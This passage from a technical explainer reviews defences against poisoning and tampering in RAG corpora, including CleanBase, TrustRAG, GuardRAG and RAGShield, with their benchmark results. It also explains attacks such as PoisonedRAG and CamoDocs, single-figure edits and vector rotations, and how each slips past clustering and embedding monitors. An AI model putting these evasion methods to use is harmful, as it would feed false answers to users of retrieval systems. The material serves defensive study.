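| Local Mahalanobis distance | PoisonCraft | Natural Questions; HotpotQA | After retrieval | AUROC 0.88; 0.80 | All rates combined |
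| Spectral analysis | PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | After retrieval | AUROC 0.80 | All rates combined |
| GMTP with DPR | PoisonedRAG and two trigger attacks | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | After retrieval | Recall 99.9–100% | Not given |
| Closeness of new documents to each other | Three false financial documents | Five documents | Ingestion | Attack success falls from 95% to 20% | Unknown |

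None of the larger tests includes plain false passages, which have nothing added to raise their rank. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss such passages and that they did not test it on any. They add that an attacker can't be sure the system will retrieve a text that hasn't been optimised. But the plain passages that Zou and colleagues planted for HotpotQA succeeded on every question.

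## Do poisoned documents give themselves away by resembling one another?

They often do when there are at least three of them, but many harmless documents resemble one another just as closely, and an attacker can avoid the resemblance. The five texts that PoisonedRAG plants for a question have embeddings that lie close together, even when no single text is unusual for the corpus. A detector can look for such groups without a trusted baseline or a list of questions to protect.

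### How CleanBase finds a group

*CleanBase*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues, searches the whole corpus for groups of similar documents before the system goes into use. It embeds every document and builds a graph in which a line between two documents means they are similar.

It first connects two documents if either is among the 10 most similar to the other, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

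Nearly every document has neighbours that are also neighbours of each other, so the program then removes most of the lines. It takes a random half of them, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and deletes every line in the graph with a similarity at or below this threshold:

τ = μ + 2.5σ

Finally, it flags every document that belongs to a clique, a group of at least three documents in which each pair still shares a line.

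Suppose the lines between posts on the retailer's forum have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold is then 0.85. Five planted posts about a 90-day refund period have similarities of 0.88 to 0.95 with each other, so the program keeps all ten lines between them and flags all five posts. Two customers' complaints about the same late parcel have a similarity of 0.87, so the program keeps the line between them too. A third complaint has a similarity of 0.86 with the first but only 0.80 with the second, so the three don't form a clique and the program doesn't flag them.

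Removing the weaker lines is essential. When Jin and colleagues skipped that step, the program flagged 99.5% of the harmless documents in Natural Questions.

### What the error bounds assume

Jin and colleagues derive upper limits for both kinds of error. For the false positive rate, the limit is:

FPR ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2) + e^λ (k − 1) λ + C(N − 1, k) p^k + O(p²)

N is the number of documents, k is 10, and p is the chance that two documents not planted for the same question have a similarity above the threshold. λ is p times the number of poisoned documents. The first term covers a harmless document with two harmless neighbours that are also similar to each other. The second covers a harmless document with poisoned neighbours, and the third covers a harmless document with so many similar documents that they fill all 10 places. C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose those 10.

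The limit is useful only if p is extremely small. Jin and colleagues note that a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations would put p below 0.01 if similarities followed a normal distribution. But at p = 0.006 in Natural Questions with 500 poisoned documents, the first term is 24% and the second is far above 100%, so the formula sets no limit. To bring the third term below 2%, an average of only about three in 2.68 million other documents could be above the threshold for each document. The true p is probably much closer to that proportion than to 0.006, because the program calculates its threshold from pairs of near neighbours, not random pairs.

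The limit on the miss rate (one minus recall) is simpler if harmless documents don't crowd the poisoned ones out of each other's top 10:

miss rate ≤ 1 − s³

Here s is the chance that two texts planted for the same question have a similarity above the threshold. It is cubed because all three pairs in a group of three must be above the threshold. If s is 0.9, the miss rate is at most 27%. With five planted texts it should be lower, since each text could belong to six groups of three.

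Both formulas wrongly treat the similarities as independent. If two documents closely resemble a third, they usually resemble each other too, so groups of three similar harmless documents are more common than independence would imply. The formulas also assume that two documents share a line only when each is among the other's top 10, a stricter rule than the one in the main experiments. The limit on the miss rate also assumes at least three planted texts per question. An attacker can choose how many texts to plant and how similar to make them, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that CleanBase offers no provable guarantee.

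### Results on six corpora

Jin and colleagues tested nine attacks on six corpora. The average false positive rate was 1.9% for eight of the attacks and 1.6% for the ninth. These are the results for the two versions of PoisonedRAG, with the false positive rate from the black-box test:

| Corpus | False positive rate | Miss rate, black-box | Miss rate, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% |
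| HotpotQA | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FEVER | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| SciFact (science) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Average | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

The white-box attack is harder to catch than the black-box attack, even though the white-box attacker, who knows more about the system, was not trying to hide. This is because the two attacks get their texts retrieved in different ways. Every text planted for a question in the black-box attack contains the question itself, so the five texts share a sentence as well as a claim. The white-box attacker's program instead tunes each text separately to match the question, so the five can differ more. Phantom, an attack that depends on a trigger word, also produces more varied texts, and CleanBase missed 16.5% of them on average.

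For five simpler attacks, which plant an instruction to give the false answer, the average miss rate was at most 2.0%. Two detectors that read each document on its own did worse overall. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, flagged 27.9% of the harmless documents. DataSentinel flagged 0.4% of them but missed 98.4% of the black-box PoisonedRAG texts. Both tools look for instructions, which a PoisonedRAG text doesn't have to contain.

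Removing the flagged documents cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%. On Natural Questions, the white-box version still succeeded on 73% of its target questions, down from 91%.

The results depend heavily on the detector's embedding model. The figures in the table are for Contriever-msmarco. With the original Contriever, CleanBase missed 41.6% of the black-box texts in Natural Questions, and with a third model, ANCE, it missed 92.6%. Jin and colleagues could compare the models because they knew which documents were poisoned. An operator would have to plant test documents to find out whether its own model works.

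### Fewer than one flag in a hundred

A false positive rate of 1.8% sounds low, but Natural Questions has 2,681,468 harmless documents, and 1.8% of them is about 48,000. The attacker planted 500 texts, five for each of 100 questions. With a miss rate of 9.6%, CleanBase finds 452 of them. The share of its flags that are right is:

precision = 452 / (48,266 + 452) = 0.9%

A reviewer would have to read about 108 flagged documents to find each poisoned one. At a minute per document, reading the whole list would take about 800 hours. The false positive rate would have to be more than a hundred times lower for half of the flags to be right.

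The same calculation for the other corpora, assuming 500 planted texts in each, shows how much depends on size:

| Corpus | Harmless documents | Harmless flagged | Poisoned flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 5 | 500 | 99% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 95 | 470 | 83% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 460 | 478 | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 48,000 | 452 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 209,000 | 495 | 0.2% |
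| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 184,000 | 435 | 0.2% |

The high values at the top come partly from the unusually large share of poisoned texts. In SciFact, 500 planted texts would make up 9% of the corpus. If the attacker planted only five, about half of the flagged texts would be poisoned.

CleanBase's flags could still narrow the search for a slower check, because a flagged document in Natural Questions is about 50 times more likely to be poisoned than one picked at random. A reviewer could also reduce the reading by judging a whole group at once. Each group has at least three members, so the 48,700 flagged documents form at most about 16,000 separate groups, of which no more than about 100 would be poisoned. If the groups had only three members each, the reviewer would still open well over a hundred harmless groups for each poisoned one.

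### When deleting harmless documents does damage

Jin and colleagues have their program, CleanBase, delete every flagged document without human review. They argue that this does little harm because other pages in a large corpus usually contain the same facts.

Their first test supports this. They asked up to 500 ordinary questions per corpus and measured how often the system retrieved at least one document with the answer. The average was 66.0% before the deletions and 65.7% after.

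Most of those questions were unrelated to the deleted documents, so Jin and colleagues ran a harder test. They sampled harmless documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged and had a language model write a question about each. On average, CleanBase's deletions lowered the share of these documents that the system retrieved from 93.8% to 85.0%, but the accuracy score only from 83.4 to 82.8.

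That is weaker evidence than it looks. PromptGuard flags far more harmless documents than CleanBase does, so most of the questions were probably about documents that CleanBase had kept. On Natural Questions, retrieval of the source documents fell by 1.8 percentage points, or about nine questions in 500, which is too few to change the average score much. Also, the accuracy score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's answer and a reference answer, so an answer with one wrong number could still score well. After PromptGuard's deletions, the system retrieved only 10% of the source documents and still scored 73.8.

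A corpus can lose a fact that appears in several documents if those documents all look alike, because CleanBase deletes every member of a group. Suppose the retailer sells in four countries and writes its four refund policies from one template, changing only the country and the number of days. The four would probably form a clique. If CleanBase deleted them all, the chatbot would have to answer refund questions from the customer forum, where a single planted post would not have been flagged. Company corpora contain many sets of similar documents, such as contracts, product sheets and successive versions of a manual. Wikipedia, the source of the three largest corpora in these tests, instead has many pages that mention the same fact in different words.

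An operator with such documents could exempt those with an approved hash. The four refund policies would then stay in the corpus, and CleanBase would search only the forum posts.

### Grouping only the retrieved passages

Other defences run after a question is asked and look for groups among the retrieved passages. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses K-means, which divides embeddings into a fixed number of groups, each around its own centroid. It then removes groups that are suspiciously tight. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies K-means to the corpus instead and excludes documents that lie too close to a centroid, whereas an outlier score would flag documents that lie far from one.

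After the grouping, TrustRAG has the language model write down what it already knows about the question and compares the passages with that. *TrustRAG* reports that resolving conflicts between the two matters more than any other part of the defence. Tests by Jin and colleagues support this. The simplest attack they tried plants a plain instruction to give the false answer. On Natural Questions, 87% of the passages left after TrustRAG's filter were still poisoned, but the attack succeeded only 2% of the time. The filter had removed very little, so the model's own knowledge must have prevented most of the false answers.

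TrustRAG reduced average attack success to about 9%, roughly the same as CleanBase. But it took 19.9 seconds per question, compared with 8.4 seconds for an ordinary system. It also reduced how often the system retrieved a document containing the answer to an ordinary question, from 66.0% to 55.4%.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, propose a version that doesn't use the model's knowledge. The program retrieves 10 passages instead of the usual five, drops near-duplicates, and groups the rest by their distance in embedding space. To set the distance limit for joining a group, it finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances, and takes the midpoint of the largest gap between them.

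In one example, the question was what title a football statistics body gave the Danish goalkeeper Peter Schmeichel in 1992. Five planted passages called him the world's best defender. Each planted passage was 0.32 to 0.36 from its closest neighbour, while each of the five harmless passages was at least 0.61 from its own. The limit was 0.49, so the planted passages formed one group and the others stayed separate.

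The program then scores each group of at least three passages and removes the one with the highest score:

suspicion = cos(q, c) × log(n + 1) / r

Here q is the question's embedding, c is the group's centroid, n is the number of passages, and r is their average distance from the centroid. Large, tight groups close to the question score highest. After the planted group was removed, the model correctly answered that Schmeichel was the world's best goalkeeper.

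Jiao and colleagues examined this resemblance in 900 cases, with 100 questions for each combination of three attacks and three question sets. The poisoned passages were on average closer to each other than to the harmless ones in 896 cases, and they all fell into one group in 862. As in CleanBase's results, the white-box PoisonedRAG texts were less alike than the black-box ones, with average distances of about 0.49 to 0.52 compared with 0.35 to 0.38, even though Jiao and colleagues used a different embedding model.

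With five planted passages per question, GuardRAG limited black-box PoisonedRAG's average success rate across six language models to 0.8% to 8.0%, depending on the question set. For the white-box version, the range was 5.7% to 16.2%. GuardRAG removed at most 10% of the harmless passages.

The 896 cases show that poisoned passages are alike, but a detector also needs harmless ones to differ. In an example from Jiao and colleagues, the system was asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, belongs to. It retrieved five planted passages that named Montgomery County and four genuine ones that named Lehigh County. All nine were short descriptions of the same small place, and they formed a single group. GuardRAG removed all nine, leaving only an advertisement for rented flats. The model still gave the right answer, presumably because it had learned it in training.

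GuardRAG removes at most one group of passages per question, and it may remove a harmless one if none is poisoned. With no attack, it discarded 11.4% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy was 90%. When Jiao and colleagues added harmless paraphrases of the correct passages, it discarded 35.6% and accuracy fell to 72%. GuardRAG can therefore mistake agreement between honest sources for an attack. Most questions to a real system don't involve an attack, so this loss of accuracy would affect far more answers than the protection does.

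### Poisoned texts that differ from each other

An attacker who knows about these defences can plant fewer texts or make them less alike. CleanBase cannot flag one or two texts because a clique needs at least three. When Jin and colleagues reduced the number of planted texts from five to two on FiQA, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG without any defence fell from 42% to 29%. Adding CleanBase did not lower the 29% further.

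They also tested texts that make the same claim in more varied ways. This is how the average results changed:

| PoisonedRAG | CleanBase's miss rate | Success without a defence | Success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, texts reworded | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| White-box, texts tuned to differ | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

Jin and colleagues stress that making poisoned texts differ from one another weakens the attack. On Natural Questions, tuning the white-box texts this way lowered their success rate from 90% to 60% even without a defence. But with CleanBase in place, they still succeeded 57% of the time.

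GuardRAG did better against a similar attack. When Jiao and colleagues let the attacker test texts against the defence and keep those that got past it, 23% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 77% without a defence. When the attacker split five texts into a set of three and a set of two, only 6% succeeded. GuardRAG removed 99% of those texts, and since it removes only one group, the two sets must nearly always have ended up in the same group.

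Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, describe an attack built around this weakness. Its texts do not repeat the question, and they differ more from each other than PoisonedRAG's do. They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three question sets, with 10 planted texts per question for both CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG, and one for CorruptRAG. These are the success rates with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

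| Question set | Attack | Under Isolation Forest | Under TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 61.6% | 8.2% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 53.2% | 30.0% |
| HotpotQA | CamoDocs | 76.1% | 29.1% |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 64.7% | 6.1% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG | 27.2% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | CamoDocs | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 58.7% | 12.4% |
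| MS MARCO | CorruptRAG | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| MS MARCO | CamoDocs | 24.5% | 15.6% |

Isolation Forest did little to stop any of the three attacks on HotpotQA. TrustRAG did much better, but CamoDocs still succeeded against it more than three times as often as PoisonedRAG did.

But HotpotQA is the best case for CamoDocs. On the other two question sets, CamoDocs beat PoisonedRAG by only about three percentage points under TrustRAG and did worse than PoisonedRAG under Isolation Forest, probably because texts that don't repeat the question are harder to retrieve.

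CorruptRAG did slightly better than CamoDocs against TrustRAG on all three question sets, even though it used a single text and no camouflage. When Jung and colleagues planted 10 CorruptRAG texts per question on HotpotQA, its success rate fell from 30.0% to 8.3% because the texts formed a group. Planting more texts therefore makes an attack less likely to get past defences that look for resemblance, and the most dangerous attacker for these defences is one who plants only one text.

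A much simpler check, which removes any retrieved passage that contains the user's question almost word for word, did work against CorruptRAG. With this check, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG succeeded on less than 12% of questions in every test, while CamoDocs still succeeded on 75.2% on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Jung and colleagues found that the check had little effect on ordinary accuracy, but their question sets rarely contain passages that repeat a whole question. The retailer's page of frequently asked questions repeats whole questions by design, so the check could remove legitimate passages from that page.

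CamoDocs texts contain words that make no sense in context, so a person reading one would probably notice, even though its embedding looks ordinary.

Jung and colleagues also tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on HotpotQA. Under Isolation Forest, CamoDocs succeeded on 75.7% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5, while PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62.2% and 61.2%. The original PoisonedRAG results came from 2023 models, and these figures suggest that newer models are still vulnerable. The two tested here are small, though, and their makers' strongest models may do better. The two models differed more under TrustRAG, where CamoDocs succeeded on 23.9% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini but only 8.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5, perhaps because Claude Haiku 4.5 relied more on what it had learned in training.

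### What TrustRAG costs when the model does not know the answer

HotpotQA is an old question set about Wikipedia, and models have learned many of the answers in training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 37.2% of the questions correctly without any documents. A defence can therefore remove useful passages in such a test without lowering accuracy much.

Jung and colleagues therefore also tried TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. No model can know the answers unless it has seen the documents. These are the results with no attack under way:

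| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | 29.13% | 49.10% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Accuracy with no documents | 3.28% | 37.20% |
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.48% | 12.78% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all of the evidence, and the system did hardly better than one with no documents. Articles about the same invented event probably resemble each other closely, and the model's memory contains nothing to support them. Jung and colleagues varied how similar the documents in a group had to be before TrustRAG removed them, but accuracy was between 4% and 13% at every setting.

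A private corpus is more like NeoQA than HotpotQA in this respect, because the retailer's refund period is not in any model's training data, or is there only in an outdated version. Before turning on such a filter, the retailer could ask its chatbot a few hundred questions about its policies with and without the filter and count how many correct answers disappear.

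## Which harmful changes barely move the embeddings?

The best-documented case is a single changed number in an otherwise unchanged passage. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" replaces one character and adds no odd words like those in CamoDocs texts. Reversing an instruction or swapping who did what to whom can also leave the embedding almost unchanged. Someone with write access to the database can alter the stored vector slightly without triggering an outlier detector.

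### One changed figure in a passage about tax

The later version of *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) measures how far changing the numbers in a passage moves its embedding. Patil changed numbers in 12 passages written in the style of US government guidance to make 174 edited versions, then compared each version with its original on two small open embedding models.

| | MiniLM | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.9989 | 0.9979 |
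| Largest cosine distance | 0.0229 | 0.0243 |
| Edits detected at a threshold of 0.05 | 0 of 174 | 0 of 174 |
| Edits detected at a threshold of 0.02 | 1 of 174 | 3 of 174 |

The size of a numerical change had no visible effect on how far the embedding moved. On MiniLM, edits that changed a figure by less than 1% moved the embedding by 0.0011 on average, as did edits that more than doubled the figure. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 moved it by only 0.00017. Across 100 edits to IRS passages, the mean similarity between the original and edited versions was 0.9996.

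These tests include no harmless edits, so they can't measure the false positive rate. An unchanged passage is at a distance of practically zero from its approved version, so an operator could in principle catch nearly every harmful edit by setting the threshold at 0.0001. But the monitor would then probably flag every corrected comma too, and a hash is better for detecting any change at all. An embedding check is useful here only if harmful edits move the embedding further than harmless ones.

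### What the theorem leaves out

Patil also offers a proof that this weakness affects every embedding model that pools token vectors into one. The model turns a passage of n tokens into n vectors, h₁ to hₙ, and averages them. If an edit changes t of the tokens, and no token's vector moves by more than B, then:

‖change in embedding‖ ≤ (t / n) × B

Editing one token in a 500-token passage could move the embedding by at most B/500. In a long enough passage, any edit to a number would move the embedding by less than any given threshold.

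The proof assumes that the vectors of the other 499 tokens stay the same. In a transformer, the design behind both MiniLM and BGE, they don't. Attention mixes information from the rest of the passage into each token's vector, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) accordingly describes such models as conditioning their representations on the surrounding text. If the unedited tokens' vectors can move by up to C, the limit becomes:

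‖change in embedding‖ ≤ (t / n) × B + ((n − t) / n) × C

As the passage gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second approaches C, so length alone doesn't guarantee that the embedding moves only slightly. The proof also covers only models that average their token vectors, while some models use the vector of a single token.

These edits moved the embeddings only slightly on the two models tested. That result doesn't depend on the proof, and it is narrower than a theorem about all embedding-based defences.

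There is also a mismatch of units. The theorem limits the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but the tables report cosine distance. For vectors of length 1, the two are related by:

Euclidean distance = √(2 × cosine distance)

A cosine distance of 0.0011 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.047. An operator who applied the 0.02 threshold to Euclidean distances would get many more alarms than expected from the table.

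### Where "1,459 times" comes from

The paper's headline figure is a "sensitivity gap" of 1,459 on MiniLM, the average change in the number divided by the change in the embedding. The formula in the theorem uses the change in dollars, whereas the text explains the result in percentages. The choice matters enormously, as the edit from $22,500 to $72,500 shows:

| Change in the number | Change in the embedding | Ratio |
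|---|---|---|
| 50,000 dollars | Cosine distance, 0.00017 | 294 million |
| 5 million cents | Cosine distance, 0.00017 | 29 billion |
| 222% | Cosine distance, 0.00017 | 13,000 |
| 222% | Euclidean distance, 0.018 | 120 |

The published average can't come from applying the formula to dollar amounts, because this one edit would raise the average over 174 edits above 1.6 million. The formula presumably uses percentages, in which case the average depends mostly on how large Patil made the edits. For example, changing $22,500 to $22,501 is a change of 0.004%. If that edit moved the embedding by the usual 0.0011, the ratio would be 0.04, meaning that the embedding moved more than the number in relative terms.

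Patil adds that the gap has no upper limit. That is true of any model whose vectors have length 1, even one that represented numbers perfectly, because two such vectors are at most 2 apart while a dollar amount can be arbitrarily large. The similarities in the first table are much better evidence than the ratio.

### Do other embedding models notice numbers?

Tests by other researchers support the finding about numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, a model should place the question of who owns over 15% of a company closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the same sentence with 5%. On average across number formats, the models chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM scored 50.6% on whole numbers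 up to 999. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model from 2025, scored 53.7% on these but about 70% on percentages.

Newer models did no better in a test of physical measurements. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) used phrases such as "2 meters" and "7 meters" to test whether 24 models could identify which of two measurements was closer to a third. The average model was right 68% of the time and the best one 75%. Both models they examined in detail placed 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 than to 3, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike in writing. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest model scored slightly below the two smaller ones.

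Neither test measures how far an edit moves the embedding of a whole passage. A model could fail both tests even if an edit moved the embedding a long way in a meaningless direction. But the results suggest that buying a newer embedding model is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Harmful edits and honest rewrites

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a single-author audit, includes the comparison missing from Patil's tests. It tested a safety check from a working system of AI agents. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that broke the original's meaning or the 15 that preserved it. Similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the harmful rewrites and from 0.869 to 0.993 for the harmless ones.

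The two ranges overlap almost completely, so lowering the distance threshold wouldn't have helped much. One harmful rewrite changed an order to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an order to administer it, and its similarity to the original was 0.9608.

Frias worked with two sets of texts, the second of which came from a separate writing session. These are the AUROCs for four kinds of edit:

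| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| A quantity or unit changes | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| A negation is added or removed | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| A condition disappears | 0.480 | 0.467 |

With AUROCs this low, the check usually scored a changed quantity as less suspicious than an honest rewrite. This is because a harmful edit can keep nearly all the original words, while restating a rule in plainer language replaces most of them. If the retailer's legal team rewrote its refund policy for readability, the embedding would probably move much further than if an attacker changed 30 to 90.

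When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept as many of the original words, the two best embedding models separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. So some embeddings contain information about meaning, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The model in the audited system did no better than chance even in a balanced comparison. Frias also tried to fix the problem with a better embedding model, a correction for shared words, and a classifier that recognises contradictions, but none clearly beat chance on the second set of texts.

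The audit's samples are small, with only 10 pairs in each cell of the balanced comparison. The texts were short instructions written by a language model, rather than documents from a RAG corpus. The audit is strong evidence against this check but weaker evidence about the whole class of such checks.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a similar filter that removes a text as redundant if its similarity to another exceeds 0.95. When two documents disagreed in Frias's tests, this filter dropped one of them 20–90% of the time, depending on the embedding model. If an attacker added a copy of the refund policy with one changed figure to a RAG corpus, such a filter might keep the copy and drop the original.

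### Negations, dates and names

How much negation moves the embedding depends on the model and the length of the text. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" on three models. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.98 between a long sentence about research grants and its negation. Two versions that affirmed the same thing and differed by two words were less similar, at 0.96.

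Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested 14 smaller models on sentences with one controlled change. A model passed if it placed a translation closer to the original English sentence than to the altered one. Negation was the easiest change to detect. The models did worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or made a term more general.

Accuracy was also 15–16% lower on paragraphs with one changed sentence than on single sentences. This supports Patil's practical claim that surrounding text hides an edit, without relying on the faulty proof.

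None of these tests replaces one name with another, such as the supplier a customer should pay. The closest they come is swapping roles, so the evidence on names is indirect.

In Patil's smaller test of 100 edits, an embedding threshold caught 79% of the passages with an outdated year but only 4% of those with a moderately changed dollar amount. Changing the year evidently moved the embedding further, but that doesn't show that the models represent time well. *TEMPS* (2026) reports that embedding-based retrieval matches documents well by topic but poorly by date.

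Artificial errors can also make a detector look better than it is. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, used embeddings to check whether a RAG system's answers agreed with their sources. On artificial errors, the method caught 94% with no false alarms. On three datasets containing real language-model errors, it wrongly flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the correct answers. An attacker's false figure is likely to resemble the real errors, because it has to sound plausible.

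### Comparing the figures themselves

Patil's remedy is to extract the numbers from the text and compare them across sources. For each figure, the program records what it refers to, any qualifier, the value and the unit, such as "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars", then looks up the same item in other passages. If three sources give $15,000 and a new document gives $15,500, the program blocks the document because no source agrees with it. If only one other source mentions the item, the program raises an alarm when the two figures disagree.

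Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications, with 430 edits that changed dollar amounts by $1 to $1,000 or reduced them by about 3%. The program detected all 430. A threshold on embeddings missed 351, or 82%. It missed $1 edits at almost the same rate as larger ones, so the 79 passages it flagged probably looked unusual before the edits.

The perfect score covers only favourable cases. The program found 199 distinct items in the publications, and Patil edited only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. If a figure appears only once, no other passage can contradict an altered version. Some of the repeated items appear in different sections of the same publication, where one insider could change both.

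The program also relies on 120 hand-written patterns to identify what each figure refers to. With the first 45, it could do this for only 40.5% of the figures. Patil added more patterns, and a rule that takes the subject from neighbouring sentences, until the share reached 99.8%. These additions were developed on the same publications used in the test, so the share could be much lower on new documents. The retailer would have to write patterns for its own policies, and its refund period would also have to appear elsewhere, such as on the order confirmation.

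Patil derives a detection rate of at least 99.5% when three correct sources are available, assuming that extraction errors are independent. In a separate test with three correct sources, the measured rate was 83.3%. The same program reads every source, so if it misreads a phrase in one, it will probably misread that phrase wherever else it appears.

Harmful changes can also escape detection when a figure is disguised. Patil tried seven kinds of disguise, and 43 of 139 altered passages went undetected, including all those with amounts written out in words. Patil argues that a language model would also find such figures harder to use, but reports no measurement of this. Current models read number words easily, so the added difficulty is probably small.

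The false-alarm rate is unknown for text that contains government figures. Patil reports no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but the program found no government figures in them to check. The IRS publications contain worked examples with invented taxpayers, and a harmless figure in one of these could easily disagree with the official amount.

### Small changes to the stored vector

An attacker can also leave the text alone and change its vector. *VectorSmuggle*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, studies a different use of this technique, where an insider hides confidential data in the vectors and smuggles it out in a backup. The tests covered more than 26,000 chunks and five embedding models. Two detectors, Isolation Forest and a one-class support vector machine, were trained on clean vectors and then scored altered ones.

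Embedding-distance monitors reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 whenever noise, scaling or a fixed shift had changed a vector's direction enough to bring its cosine similarity with the original below 0.95. But they performed near chance on small rotations for every combination of embedding model and corpus.

A rotation R turns every vector but keeps all lengths and all angles between the rotated vectors:

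(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

In the earlier two-number example, the refund policy was at (4, 3) and the delivery page at (5, 12). Rotating both 2 degrees away from the question leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. The refund policy's similarity to the question falls from 0.80 to 0.78 and the delivery page's from 0.38 to 0.35, so their ranking stays the same. A detector that learned the overall spread of the vectors has almost no change to detect. Larger rotations were detectable on real text, with AUROCs of about 0.92 and then at least 0.99 as the angle increased, because the vectors no longer fitted the finer structure of the clean ones.

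Rotations this small wouldn't change what the chatbot says about refunds. To hide the true policy from searches, an attacker would have to move its vector much further, and the preprint doesn't test that. But a vector moved into another ordinary part of the corpus wouldn't be an outlier there.

The preprint's remedy is VectorPin, a protocol by the same author. When the embedding model produces a vector, the program signs a short record containing a hash of the vector, a hash of the source text and the model's name. Before using a chunk, the system can check all three, and separate error codes show whether the vector, the text or the model fails to match. Any later change to the vector, however small, causes a mismatch. None of the seven vector databases and libraries surveyed in the preprint has such a check built in.

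The binding to the model also lets an operator see which vectors still come from the old model after an upgrade. The check requires the exact numbers in each vector, so a database that keeps only a compressed copy would fail it.

VectorPin cannot detect changes made to the refund policy before the program embeds and signs it. Version 1 also could not detect when someone copied a valid record, with its text and vector, into another collection, unless the operator had included the collection and document numbers in the signed data. VectorPin's documentation now describes version 2, whose format is incompatible with version 1, so older records need a separate verifier.

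### The same edit under each check

Suppose the passage with the $22,500 deduction is in a corpus that uses all of these checks. An outsider breaks into the database and changes the stored figure to $72,500. Or an insider with a signing key makes the same change in the source document and approves it.

| Check | Outsider edits the stored text | Insider edits and signs the source |
|---|---|---|
| Hash against the approved one | No match | Match, because the insider approved the new hash |
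| Cosine distance from the old version | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| Signature on the text | Invalid | Valid |
| VectorPin | Text does not match | Valid |
| Figures compared across sources | Conflict | Conflict, if another source still has $22,500 |

About half of the hash's 256 bits change in both cases, while the embedding hardly moves. The insider gets past the hash check because the system compares the document with the version an authorised person last approved. But the old and new hashes differ, so a log the insider can't edit would show which document changed, when, and whose key approved it.

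## How can ordinary drift be told from tampering?

The text of a changed document rarely shows whether the cause was ordinary drift or tampering, so an operator has to consider the hash, embedding distance and provenance record together, and count how many documents changed at once.

*AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, treats poisoned data and drift as separate risks and calls the distinction crucial. As a rule of thumb, it says that a slow change in a system's accuracy and performance is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack.

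The rule works poorly for a RAG corpus. Two of the guidance's own examples of drift are abrupt: a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, and a company merger. A new product line or embedding model can also change a corpus overnight. Tampering can be as small as changing 30 days to 90, or as slow as the attack Kloft and Laskov analysed, which moves a baseline one document at a time. The speed of a change can help an operator decide what to look at first, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

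### Three kinds of drift

A source document can change, the corpus can take on new subjects, or the operator can change the embedding model or the way it cuts documents into chunks. These leave different traces:

| Change | Document hashes | Chunk hashes | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal team revises the refund policy | That document's hash changes | At least one changes | That document's vectors move, by a little or a lot |
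| Retailer starts selling garden furniture | Old ones stay the same, new ones appear | Old ones stay the same, new ones appear | Old vectors stay put, many new ones lie far from the baseline |
| New embedding model | Stay the same | Stay the same | Every vector changes |
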